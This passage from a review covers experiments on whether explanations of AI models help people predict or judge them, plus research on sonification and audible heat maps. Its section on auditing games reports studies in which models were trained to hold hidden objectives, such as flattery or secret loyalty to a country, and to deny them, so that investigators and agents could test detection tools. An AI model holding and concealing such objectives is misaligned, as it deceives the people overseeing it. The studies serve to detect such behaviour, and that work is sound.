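A model is simulatable if a person can predict what it will do with new inputs. In forward simulation, a task in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme, people guess a model's output from an input and an explanation. This is often too easy. For example, a LIME explanation includes a predicted probability that practically reveals the output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two stricter tests. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the model's output and predicted its output for an altered version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong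 on half of the inputs, so knowing the right answers didn't help.

The 32 participants, all students with some training in computer science or statistics, gave 2,166 responses. One model judged sentences from film reviews, and another predicted from personal data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points for incomes, with a margin of error of 9, but by only 1 point for reviews, with a margin of 10. A method that shows a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. None of the other 18 changes that Hase and Bansal report was statistically significant. Twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce one significant result on average even if no explanation had any effect, so two are weak evidence of success.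 But the margins of error are wide enough to hide real benefits.

One failure shows what the explanations lacked. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. Every word listed in LIME's explanation had a weight below 0.04, so nothing in it suggested that these changes would matter. Only 7 of 13 predictions were right. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this kind of failure can happen.

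Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. These ratings didn't detectably predict whether participants got the altered version right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Surveying how much users like an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

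*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that earlier studies also had mixed results. In one, people who saw only an attention-based explanation could often tell what the model's output was. In another, highlighting parts of a picture didn't help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. The first result shows that the explanation contained information about that output, but it doesn't show that people learned how the model treats new inputs.

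### Better decisions or more agreement

Most people who use a model want the right answer, not to predict what the model will say. Several studies had reported that explanations helped people decide, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in these studies were far more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people with the model's help were right 75% of the time, which was better than people alone (51%) but worse than the model alone (87%). Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their accuracy.

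Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers either to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, which the model got right 84% of the time, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test, which it got right 65% of the time. Some participants saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

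For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. When the model also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy was 88%, which wasn't significantly different. Results were similar for the other two tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the model's answer raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, which left little net change. Book reviews were a partial exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5 points when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy for people to spot.

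*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

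On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did best where people alone outperformed the AI. In an experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

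Whether an experiment supplied explanations made no significant difference, and neither did displays of the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to put less effort into both, which goes a little further than their evidence. The experiments they compared also differed in their tasks, models and participants, so averaging could easily have hidden a benefit from one particular kind of explanation. About 85% of the results also came from choices between fixed options, whereas people often use language models to write.

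### When agreement pays

If explanations make people agree with a model more often, their effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an editor answers yes-or-no questions with a model's advice. An explanation raises her acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 80%, and her acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 60%. She is right when she accepts correct advice or rejects wrong advice, so if p is the share of advice that is correct,

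accuracy = p × (acceptance of correct advice) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

| Model is right | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 | +4 points |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 | −5 points |

The editor reacts to the explanation in the same way in both rows. The gain and the loss cancel when 10p = 20(1 − p), that is, when the model is right two thirds of the time. Even in the first row, where the model is right 80% of the time, she would have done better by always following it.

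She has also become worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between her two acceptance rates fell from 30 points to 20. This gap doesn't depend on p, so it better measures whether an explanation helps someone judge advice. If the model was right 80% of the time, the explanation would have looked like a success in a study that reported only her accuracy.

Researchers call the goal "appropriate reliance", and usually define it as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that this definition makes appropriate reliance depend on luck. Suppose two people with identical financial data apply for a loan, and a model predicts that both will repay. One does and the other doesn't. By the usual definition, a banker who followed the model relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the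 other, although nothing distinguished the applicants in advance. Fok and Weld would rather judge the banker's strategy, which is appropriate if she follows the model when she can expect it to do better than she would. But luck tends to average out over many decisions, so the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice remain useful for comparing groups in an experiment.

### Sources and contradictions

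Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured both rates using text written by language models. They define an explanation as details that support an answer, whether or not those details describe how the model arrived at it. They asked 308 adults in the US eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta. Participants didn't know that half of the responses were wrong. Some responses contained an explanation, some had links to three sources, some had both and some had neither.

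| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Gap | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them. The first gap is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

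Explanations again raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more for right answers, so accuracy rose by about 3 points even though Theta was right only half the time. The invented editor's accuracy fell by 5 points with a model that was also right half the time. Whether explanations help can therefore depend on how much they raise agreement with right answers and with wrong ones, as well as on the model's accuracy. None of the combinations did much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

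Sources raised participants' agreement with Theta's right answers and lowered it with its wrong ones, though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may exist because more careful participants clicked more often.

For three of the 12 questions in the pool, the explanation of the wrong answer contradicted itself. In the one about Brazil, the language model wrote that the country has more than two thirds of the continent's population, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions came from the model and were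 not randomly assigned, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

### Showing how sure the model is

A different approach is to tell people how likely the model's answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) had 301 participants estimate this probability after reading an answer and its explanation, and compared their estimates with the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For short answers, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true.

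The model's confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The model's probabilities therefore contained useful information that its explanations didn't convey.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54% at this with long explanations and 57% with only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", which isn't a meaningful difference.

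Steyvers and colleagues made the models write "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of their actual confidence, and participants' estimates of accuracy followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the phrases work as a display, but they are useful only if they reflect a computed quantity. Three tones could convey the same three levels, provided listeners learned which was which.

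The matching phrases didn't improve the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants weren't experts, and someone who learns that A is probably wrong still doesn't know whether to pick B, C or D.

Other designers mark uncertainty within the text. Kim and colleagues cite studies of displays that highlighted uncertain parts of a response or added cautious phrases, and only some of these helped people rely on the model appropriately. One difficulty is choosing which uncertainty to show. A model that gives "are" a probability of 0.60 may give most of the remaining probability to "were". If a display highlighted "are" as uncertain, a reader could think a fact was in doubt when only the tense was.

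Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, developed and evaluated eight visual conventions for marking uncertainty in language model summaries, mainly for intelligence analysts. They describe the project as exploratory, and much of its output is designs and prototypes. Nelen (2024), in *Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist*, built a web tool that shows uncertainty together with feature attribution and contrastive explanations. The data scientists who evaluated it found that it helped them understand a model but didn't give them the insights they needed to make the model more accurate.

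### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld think that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it helps a person check the answer, and that this accounts for most of these results. Suppose a model's answer is that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the model also draws the path, the person only has to see whether it crosses a wall. A bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one, so this check can confirm the answer but can't refute it.

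When checking is easy, even a poor model can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who gets 80% of answers right alone, with a model that gets only 10% right. If its explanations always reveal whether it is right, she can accept those 10% and solve the rest herself:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Most explanations of AI decisions don't let a reader check whether the decision is right. Highlighted words in a film review show what the model may have relied on, but a reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether it is positive. If the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace is enough to check the model's answer.

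In support, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results. In all five cases where they judge that the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed checking after the results were published, and some of their judgments are debatable. For example, they classify the written arguments in Bansal and colleagues' logic questions as impossible to check, although a careful reader can often find the flaw in a two-sentence argument.

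Kim and colleagues' later experiment is a fairer test, and it mostly supports them. Sources and contradictions both gave participants a way to catch wrong answers, and when either was present, participants agreed less with Theta's wrong answers. Fluent explanations with neither made participants more likely to accept wrong answers. But participants often didn't use the sources or contradictions to check, so an explanation that makes checking easy may also need to make people want to check.

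Steyvers and colleagues' result is a partial exception. Phrases such as "I am not sure" don't help anyone check an answer, but they did help participants recognize doubtful answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. The participants' own answers didn't improve, which is what Fok and Weld would predict.

Fok and Weld add that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps someone check the decision. "The subject is 'keys', which is plural" lets an editor confirm that "are" is correct, even if the model only matched the verb to the first noun. Such an explanation wouldn't satisfy someone like CK, who needed to know which of her data had actually led to the refusal. Fok and Weld limit their argument to decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help find faults in a model.

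### Looking for a planted behaviour

Auditing games test this other use. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behavior, then ask investigators to find out what is wrong with it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can check the investigators' conclusions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate one such model, and three found its hidden objective. Those three teams could inspect the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The result therefore doesn't show how much interpretability tools contributed.

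In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically, using an AI agent instead of human investigators. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

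With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its success rate rose most, to 58.0%, with the addition of a second language model that wrote many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. When the agent wrote the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, so the improvement seems to have come from the number and variety of the openings.

Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

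The comparison put the logit lens and the autoencoders at somewhat of a disadvantage. Sheshadri and colleagues applied them to hidden states from 50 general prompts, while the agent could give the second language model a hint about what to look for. A behaviour that appears only in conversations about one country might not show up in those 50 prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. It didn't use these tools often enough, couldn't separate the useful output from noise or didn't turn a clue into the right guess. The experiment doesn't show whether a person would do better or worse with the same output.

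*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures how much a tool improves an AI agent's predictions, compared with those of an agent without the tool. The design is close to Hase and Bansal's, but with an agent in place of the students. According to the paper, results from auditing games can vary with how researchers planted the behaviour, and tools that find planted behaviours may not find those that arise naturally. Prediction tests don't need a planted behaviour. For example, a model may have learned to match verbs to the first noun without anyone knowing. People can still predict what it will write after "Beside the keys the cabinet" and then run it to check.

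## Listening experiments: what people can learn from data turned into sound

People in the experiments so far read words, highlighting or sentences. Most of what researchers know about learning from data by ear comes from fields outside AI, such as medicine and factory monitoring. But the limits of hearing don't depend on the data, so they also apply to numbers from a language model.

### What counts as sonification

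In 1999, Gregory Kramer and colleagues defined sonification as "the transformation of data relations into perceived relations in an acoustic signal", for communication or interpretation. This definition includes the listener, because someone has to perceive the relations. Walker and Nees (2011) note in *Theory of Sonification* that the definition has lasted.

Artists later took up the term, and engineers developed interactive techniques that it didn't clearly cover. Hermann (2008), in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Sonification and Auditory Display*, therefore proposed four conditions:

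1. The sound reflects objective properties or relations in the data.
2. A precise rule determines how the data change the sound.
3. The same data, with the same actions by the user, always produce a sound with the same structure.
4. The system also works with other data, and people can use it repeatedly with the same data.

The tune made from five attention weights meets all four conditions. If a pianist looked at the weights and improvised a different melody each time, the result would fail the second and third, even if it clearly conveyed that "keys" had the largest weight. None of the conditions requires a listener to understand anything. They also allow some surprising cases. On his web page about the definition, *Sonification*, Hermann accepts that instrumental music is a sonification of the player's actions if those actions are treated as data. He adds that some requirements may be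 missing and asks for suggestions.

García-Benito (2026), in *What Is Sonification?*, goes further in separating the sound from its audience. He argues that the rule for turning data into sound makes something a sonification, whether people hear it in a laboratory or a concert hall. If light sensors control the loudness of an electronic instrument by a consistent rule, the result is sonification, even in a musical performance. He compares it to a map, which is still a map when printed on wallpaper. Whether anyone can learn from the sound is a separate question for other fields, to be studied with their own methods, such as statistics and listening tests.

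Some recent definitions also require that a listener can interpret the result. García-Benito's usage has an advantage for judging explanations, because calling a display a "sonification" doesn't imply that it works. Under this usage, the tune of attention weights counts as a sonification because it follows a rule, even though nobody has yet shown that a listener learns anything from it.

### From data to sound

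Audification, the most direct technique, plays a series of measurements as a sound wave, usually after speeding them up. *Natural Language Interaction for Morphology-Aware Audification* (Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt, 2026) applies it to a 125-minute recording of the 2004 Sumatra earthquake. The software speeds the recording up by a factor of 5,386, so it lasts 1.4 seconds. A ground movement that repeats every ten seconds becomes a tone of about 539 Hz (0.1 × 5,386). The speed affects both duration and pitch, so halving it would double the length and lower every tone by an octave.

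Audification needs data in a meaningful order. The 768 numbers in a GPT-2 hidden state would make a 17-millisecond click at a CD's sampling rate. But their order is arbitrary. An engineer could reorder them throughout the model without changing its output, yet the click would sound different.

An earcon is a short, fixed motif that stands for an event, such as the sound some computers play when a user empties the trash. Ballatore, Gordon and Boone (2018) distinguish earcons from sonification in *Sonifying data uncertainty with sound dimensions*. A listener could learn from an earcon that a word's surprisal had passed 10 bits, but not by how much. Auditory icons serve a similar purpose but use everyday sounds, such as breaking glass.

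In parameter mapping, data values set properties of a sound. Waterfield and Bornmann (2026), in *SoniMet*, call it the most widely used sonification technique and apply it to researchers' careers. Their web tool plays a note for each publication. With the settings they describe, pitch depends on how the publication's citation count compares with the average for its field and year, and loudness depends on the count itself. A paper with 1.8 times the average plays as the D above middle C. They say that user studies still have to establish whether this is as helpful as a chart.

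Model-based sonification uses the data to build a virtual object, which stays silent until the user does something to it. For example, each data point could be a weight on a spring. A tap would set nearby weights vibrating, and a dense cluster would sound different from a lone point. Listeners can explore freely, but they have to learn how the object behaves before they can learn anything about the data.

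### The settings of a mapping

For pitch, a simple rule finds where a data value x lies within its range, then picks the note at the same place in a range of notes:

u = (x − lowest x) / (highest x − lowest x)

pitch = lowest note + u × (highest note − lowest note)

In the earlier tune, x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the notes go from middle C to 20 semitones above it. The data don't determine any of these settings, and each can change what a listener hears.

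If the designer sets the range from the lowest and highest x in each text instead of fixing it at 0 to 1, small differences can sound large. The nearly equal weights 0.19, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.21 would spread over all 20 semitones. With the fixed range, their notes would differ by less than half a semitone.

The scale also matters because people hear equal ratios of frequency as equal steps. Spacing the notes evenly in semitones therefore makes equal differences in the data sound equal. If a designer instead spaces them evenly in hertz, from 220 to 880, the middle value plays at 550 Hz, which is about 16 semitones above the bottom note and only 8 below the top. The lower half of the data would then sound about twice as spread out as the upper half.

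Polarity is the direction of the mapping, and reversing it can turn a conclusion around. With negative polarity, u becomes 1 − u, so large weights get low notes. The last column shows the weights that a listener would work out if she wrongly assumed that high notes meant large weights:

| Token | Attention weight | Semitones above middle C, positive polarity | Semitones above middle C, negative polarity | Weight inferred from the negative version |
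|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2 | 18 | 0.90 |
| keys | 0.55 | 11 | 9 | 0.45 |
| to | 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0.95 |
| cabinet | 0.25 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |

She would conclude that the head drew least on "keys" and most on "to" and "the". The inferred weights add up to 4 instead of 1, but few people could notice that by ear.

Without instructions, listeners are likely to mistake an increase in the data for a decrease, or the reverse. On a chart, "up" almost always means "more", but listeners are almost evenly split on whether a rising pitch means a larger or smaller object, or more or less money (Neuhoff, 2019, *Is Sonification Doomed to Fail?*). For size, this may be because large things tend to make deep sounds.

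### What listeners can and can't hear

Hearing is most precise for timing. In laboratory tests, people can detect a silent gap of two or three milliseconds in a burst of noise. Practised listeners can also hear a difference in frequency of well under 1% between two pure tones, while a semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, is about 6%. In the attention tune, a semitone corresponds to a difference in weight of 0.05, so these listeners could hear much smaller differences in weight.

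Vision is still more precise than hearing in most other respects. Neuhoff reports that people need about twice the percentage change to notice a difference in pitch as in line length, which favours the bar chart. Vision's advantage is much larger for location, where listeners can separate directions one or two degrees apart and viewers can separate details about 60 times finer.

People are also much better at comparing notes than at identifying them. Very few have absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference, so most listeners who heard only the note for "keys" couldn't tell that it meant 0.55. Playing middle C first would help, but listeners would have to remember it while the other notes played, whereas the axis of a chart stays visible.

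Listeners also have trouble when several notes play at once. In a 1989 experiment by the musicologist David Huron, even trained musicians made many more mistakes counting the voices in a piece when there were more than three. Neuhoff adds that musicians are good at following one stream of sound and ignoring the others, but novices struggle. If the 12 heads of one GPT-2 layer were played as 12 simultaneous melodies, nearly everyone would find them too hard to follow.

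Using different properties of one note doesn't fully solve this, because they affect each other. For example, a change in loudness can alter how listeners hear a change in pitch. If pitch stood for attention weight and loudness for surprisal, a listener might hear a change in surprisal as a change in weight. People also hear a rise in pitch, loudness or tempo as larger than an equal fall, so a value that rose by ten and then fell by ten might seem to end higher than it began.

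### Hearing seizures

Some patients in intensive care have seizures without convulsions. Doctors can detect these with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, but reading one takes training. In one study of urgent EEGs at several North American university hospitals, the first interpretation took about three hours on average.

Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting silent seizures by their sound*, tested whether people without EEG training could hear seizures in EEG recordings turned into sound. They used the EEG signal to control the pitch, loudness and vowel-like quality of a synthetic voice. A normal recording sounds fairly steady, while a seizure gives the voice a loud, strong rhythm. They selected 84 recordings of 15 seconds each. Three senior specialists had classified 7 of these as seizures, 25 as seizure-like patterns and 52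 as neither.

After a four-minute training video, 34 medical students and 30 nurses listened to one channel from each side of the head and judged whether it was a seizure. Twelve neurologists and most of the students also judged the recordings from ordinary charts. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that people caught, and specificity is the share of other recordings that they correctly ruled out:

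| Group and display | Seizures only: sensitivity | Seizures only: specificity | With seizure-like patterns: sensitivity | With seizure-like patterns: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologists, chart | 86% | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Students, chart | 76% | 65% | 62% | 65% |
| Students, sound | 98% | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| Nurses, sound | 95% | 65% | 77% | 82% |

The study's summary reports that the students had 98% sensitivity and 85% specificity, but these figures are based on different definitions of a case. If only seizures count as cases, a typical student caught nearly all 7 seizure recordings but also flagged about 26 of the other 77. About 18 of those were seizure-like patterns, which even specialists find hard to tell from seizures. The sound therefore worked well for deciding which patients a specialist should look at first. Parvizi and colleagues recommend it for this purpose but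 say it can't replace the usual reading of an EEG.

The students did much better with sound than with charts, but the tests also differed in other ways. The charts showed 18 channels, while the sound used only two. Students who saw a chart chose from a list of findings that included several technical terms, while listeners only had to answer "seizure" or "nonseizure" or say they didn't know. The training video also prepared them for the listening test. A two-channel chart with its own four-minute video might also have helped the students. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of the improvement came from sound.

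Listeners appear to need training. In *Rapidly Learned Identification of Epileptic Seizures from Sonified EEG* (Loui, Koplin-Green and colleagues, 2014), they did no better than chance at first and improved after a short training session. That study used a different rule for turning EEGs into sound, so the need for training may vary with the rule.

Parvizi and colleagues chose their recordings in advance, which leaves open how well the method works with real patients. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care*, a review, describes a later study of 34 patients in intensive care. Doctors without epilepsy training listened to 30 seconds from each side of the brain. Their sensitivity to prolonged seizures without convulsions rose from 0% with clinical suspicion alone to 100% with the sound, and their specificity rose from 76% to 85%. The sound influenced treatment decisions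 in 40% of cases. These results are encouraging, but a group of 34 patients may contain very few with such seizures. The study also compared the sound with having no EEG at all, so the improvement reflects the value of the recording as much as the value of turning it into sound. Karon reports in *Sonified EEG Could Be Useful Triage Tool* that Parvizi and a co-author invented the method and co-founded a start-up that has licensed it.

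### Listening while doing something else

People can notice a sound without facing its source, so sound could help someone monitor a process while working on something else. Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma (2016) tested this in *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring*. They had 18 people solve arithmetic problems while monitoring a simulated factory, whose machines they had to supply, empty and maintain. Each participant worked under three conditions: with a screen only, with a screen and warning sounds, and with a screen and a continuous forest soundscape that reflected events in the factory.

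Participants looked after the factory significantly better with the soundscape than in the other two conditions. This may be because a warning comes only when something is already wrong, while a continuous sound lets people hear a problem develop. Participants had the screen in every condition, so the experiment supports adding sound to a visual display.

The soundscape had no significant effect on the arithmetic. According to the study's *Supplementary Material Part A* (2016), participants solved an average of 131 problems with the screen only, 127 with warnings and 125 with the soundscape. Standard deviations were about 30, so an experiment with 18 people could easily miss a small drop in performance. For one machine, participants stepped in only after it had stopped in 4 of 65 cases with the screen only, 3 of 61 with warnings and 1 of 56 with the soundscape. These late interventions were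 least common with the soundscape, but there were too few to conclude much.

### Hearing uncertainty

Other experiments have tested which sounds people associate with uncertainty. Ballatore and colleagues played 26 pairs of sounds to 33 people, who judged which sound in each pair was more certain. The pairs covered 13 properties, including pitch, duration and harmony. Loudness, order (a regular or irregular sequence) and clarity (an undistorted or distorted sound) were the most intuitive.

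In the first experiment of *Two Empirical Studies on Audiovisual Semiotics of Uncertainty* (Vriend, Hägele and Weiskopf, 2025), 170 people heard a sound change in pitch, loudness or tempo and chose which of two circles matched it. Agreement was high for several pairs: 86% matched a higher pitch with a brighter circle, 84% matched a louder sound with a larger one, and 83% matched a louder sound with a sharper one. People also tended to answer faster for the pairs they agreed on most.

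In the second experiment, 185 people judged whether such combinations meant a high or a low probability. Pitch with brightness, the favourite pair in the first experiment, was poorly suited to showing probability, so designers can't assume that a sound and a colour that go well together also suit the quantity they represent. These studies measured what people found natural, but didn't ask them to read a value or make a decision. The ratings Hase and Bansal's participants gave didn't predict how much they had learned, and preferences for sounds could mislead in the same way.

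Zhu, in *The psychophysics of entropy judgments for musical note sequences*, came closer to testing what people can extract. Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In Zhu's experiment, 46 people listened to eight-second sequences of 64 piano notes, drawn from eight pitches, and judged each sequence "mostly same" or "mostly different". The sequences had entropies from 0.87 to 3 bits. Entropy is 3 bits when all eight pitches are equally common, and it falls as one becomes more common than the others. The more entropy a sequence had, the more often people answered "mostly different". The two answers were equally common at 2.19 bits for people who received feedback and 2.09 for those who didn't, both close to the 2-bit boundary used in the feedback. But Zhu analysed each group as if it were a single person, so there could be large differences between listeners that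 the results don't show.

The listeners may not have been hearing entropy. Zhu suggests that they may have estimated how often the most common note occurred, and a computer simulation of this strategy classified all 96 sequences correctly. The two quantities changed together in the experiment, but they don't always. If two notes each make up half of a sequence, the entropy is 1 bit. If one note makes up half and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is about 2.4 bits. Someone who followed only the most common note would judge these sequences to be the same. If the notes represented a language model's probabilities, this listener couldn't tell a choice between two words from a choice among many.

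### Neuhoff's doubts and the replies

In 2019, Neuhoff asked why so few people used sonification for complex data after more than 20 years of research. Most everyday examples were simple signals, such as the chime for an unfastened seat belt. He blamed the limits of hearing, the large differences between listeners and the researchers' backgrounds. Of 1,103 papers from the field's main conference, 74% contained the word "music", and over 30% of their authors worked in a music-related institution or department. People who hear fine differences easily may design sounds that others can't follow.

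He recommends that scientific sonification focus on timing, largely give up simple mappings to pitch and loudness, and be tested on the poorest listeners among its intended users. Everyday sounds such as footsteps might work better than abstract tones. He also wants designers to decide whether they are making art or a scientific display, because attempts to combine the two often fail at both. SoniMet, for example, offers optional drums and a bass line, and Waterfield and Bornmann themselves warn that musical aims could get in the way of the data.

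Michael Nees, whose defence of sonification Neuhoff discusses, thinks the field doesn't need one hugely popular application. He considers a sound successful if it conveys the intended information in a suitable setting. In *Eight Components of a Design Theory of Sonification* (Nees, 2019), he attributes the field's slow progress partly to a lack of theory. He argues that sonification needs a theory for designing things, which differs from theories of natural science.

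Enge (2024), in *Audio-Visual Data Analytics*, responds differently, by combining sight and hearing. A picture has limited space and a sound has limited time, so each could convey what doesn't fit in the other. The factory experiment supports this idea for monitoring, and its forest sounds also resemble what Neuhoff recommends. The EEG study partly departs from his advice because it used pitch and loudness, but both followed the same signal, so a listener who confused them would still have heard the same rhythm.

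Neuhoff's criticism is strongest when sound has to convey exact values or several variables at once. None of the experiments described here shows that listeners can read precise numbers from a sound. In the EEG, uncertainty and entropy studies, they mostly chose between two answers. The best results came from a changing rhythm and from a process people had to follow while their eyes were busy. A table gives the exact attention weight on "keys". Sound is more likely to be useful for something that unfolds over time, such as how surprisal rises and falls over a long text.

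### Blind and low-vision users

Researchers often mention people who can't see a chart as a reason for developing sonification, but few have designed for them. Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt surveyed 57 sonification tools from 1990 to 2025. Only nine were explicitly for blind or low-vision users, and four of those were still active. Several of the others had been discontinued when their funding ended. Most of the 57 tools relied on visual controls, with sound as an extra.

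According to Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt, Wanda Díaz-Merced's doctoral research found that sound helped both blind and sighted researchers detect patterns in astrophysical data. But even an informative sound isn't much use to a blind researcher who needs a sighted colleague to upload the file and adjust the sliders.

Their own system is designed to remove this obstacle. A user uploads a recording and describes what it contains. The software turns the recording into sound by speeding it up, and a language model explains in text what the user will hear. The user can then ask for particular events or change the duration by typing or dictating, and a screen reader reads the answers aloud. The language model receives only numbers calculated by the software, not the recording itself.

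Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt conclude that every claim in the language model's output can be traced back to one of these numbers. That seems too optimistic, since GPT-3.5 added content that was not in the attribution scores when it turned them into sentences. In automated tests, the new system reported the numbers reliably, but blind users cannot check its output against a chart. As of July 2026, an evaluation with blind and low-vision participants was under way, partly to find out whether they can complete a whole analysis without sighted help.

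For these users, speech is often the main alternative to a tune. A screen reader can read out exact values, such as "keys, 0.55", which makes the tune of five attention weights unnecessary. Speech is slower for larger amounts of data. The tune of 60 recovered shares lasts six seconds, but reading them aloud at one value a second would take a minute. A blind researcher could listen to the whole grid first and then ask for the exact value of any note that stood out. An experiment could test whether this works better than a short spoken summary, using blind participants and a grid whose pattern the experimenters already know.

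## Sound as an explanation of audio and image classifiers

If a model's input is sound, a designer can explain an output by replaying the part of the recording that led to it, without teaching listeners a rule for interpreting it. Photographs and text have no sound to replay, so a designer who wants to explain an image classifier by ear has to invent a rule for turning data into sound and teach it to listeners. Listeners also need to know such a rule to understand attention weights played as notes.

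### Audible heat maps

An audio classifier gives a recording a label, such as "siren" or "dog". Attribution methods can score the parts of a recording much as they score words. These parts are either samples (the thousands of measurements per second that make up a digital recording) or cells of a spectrogram. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes that many explanations of such models are still visual or numerical, such as heat maps drawn over spectrograms. Few people can read a spectrogram, even with a heat map drawn over it.

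An audible heat map multiplies each audio sample by its relevance score and plays the result. If three successive samples are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2, and their scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the loudspeaker plays 0.45, −0.08 and 0. Passages that contributed nothing to the label are silent, and a listener may still recognize what remains.

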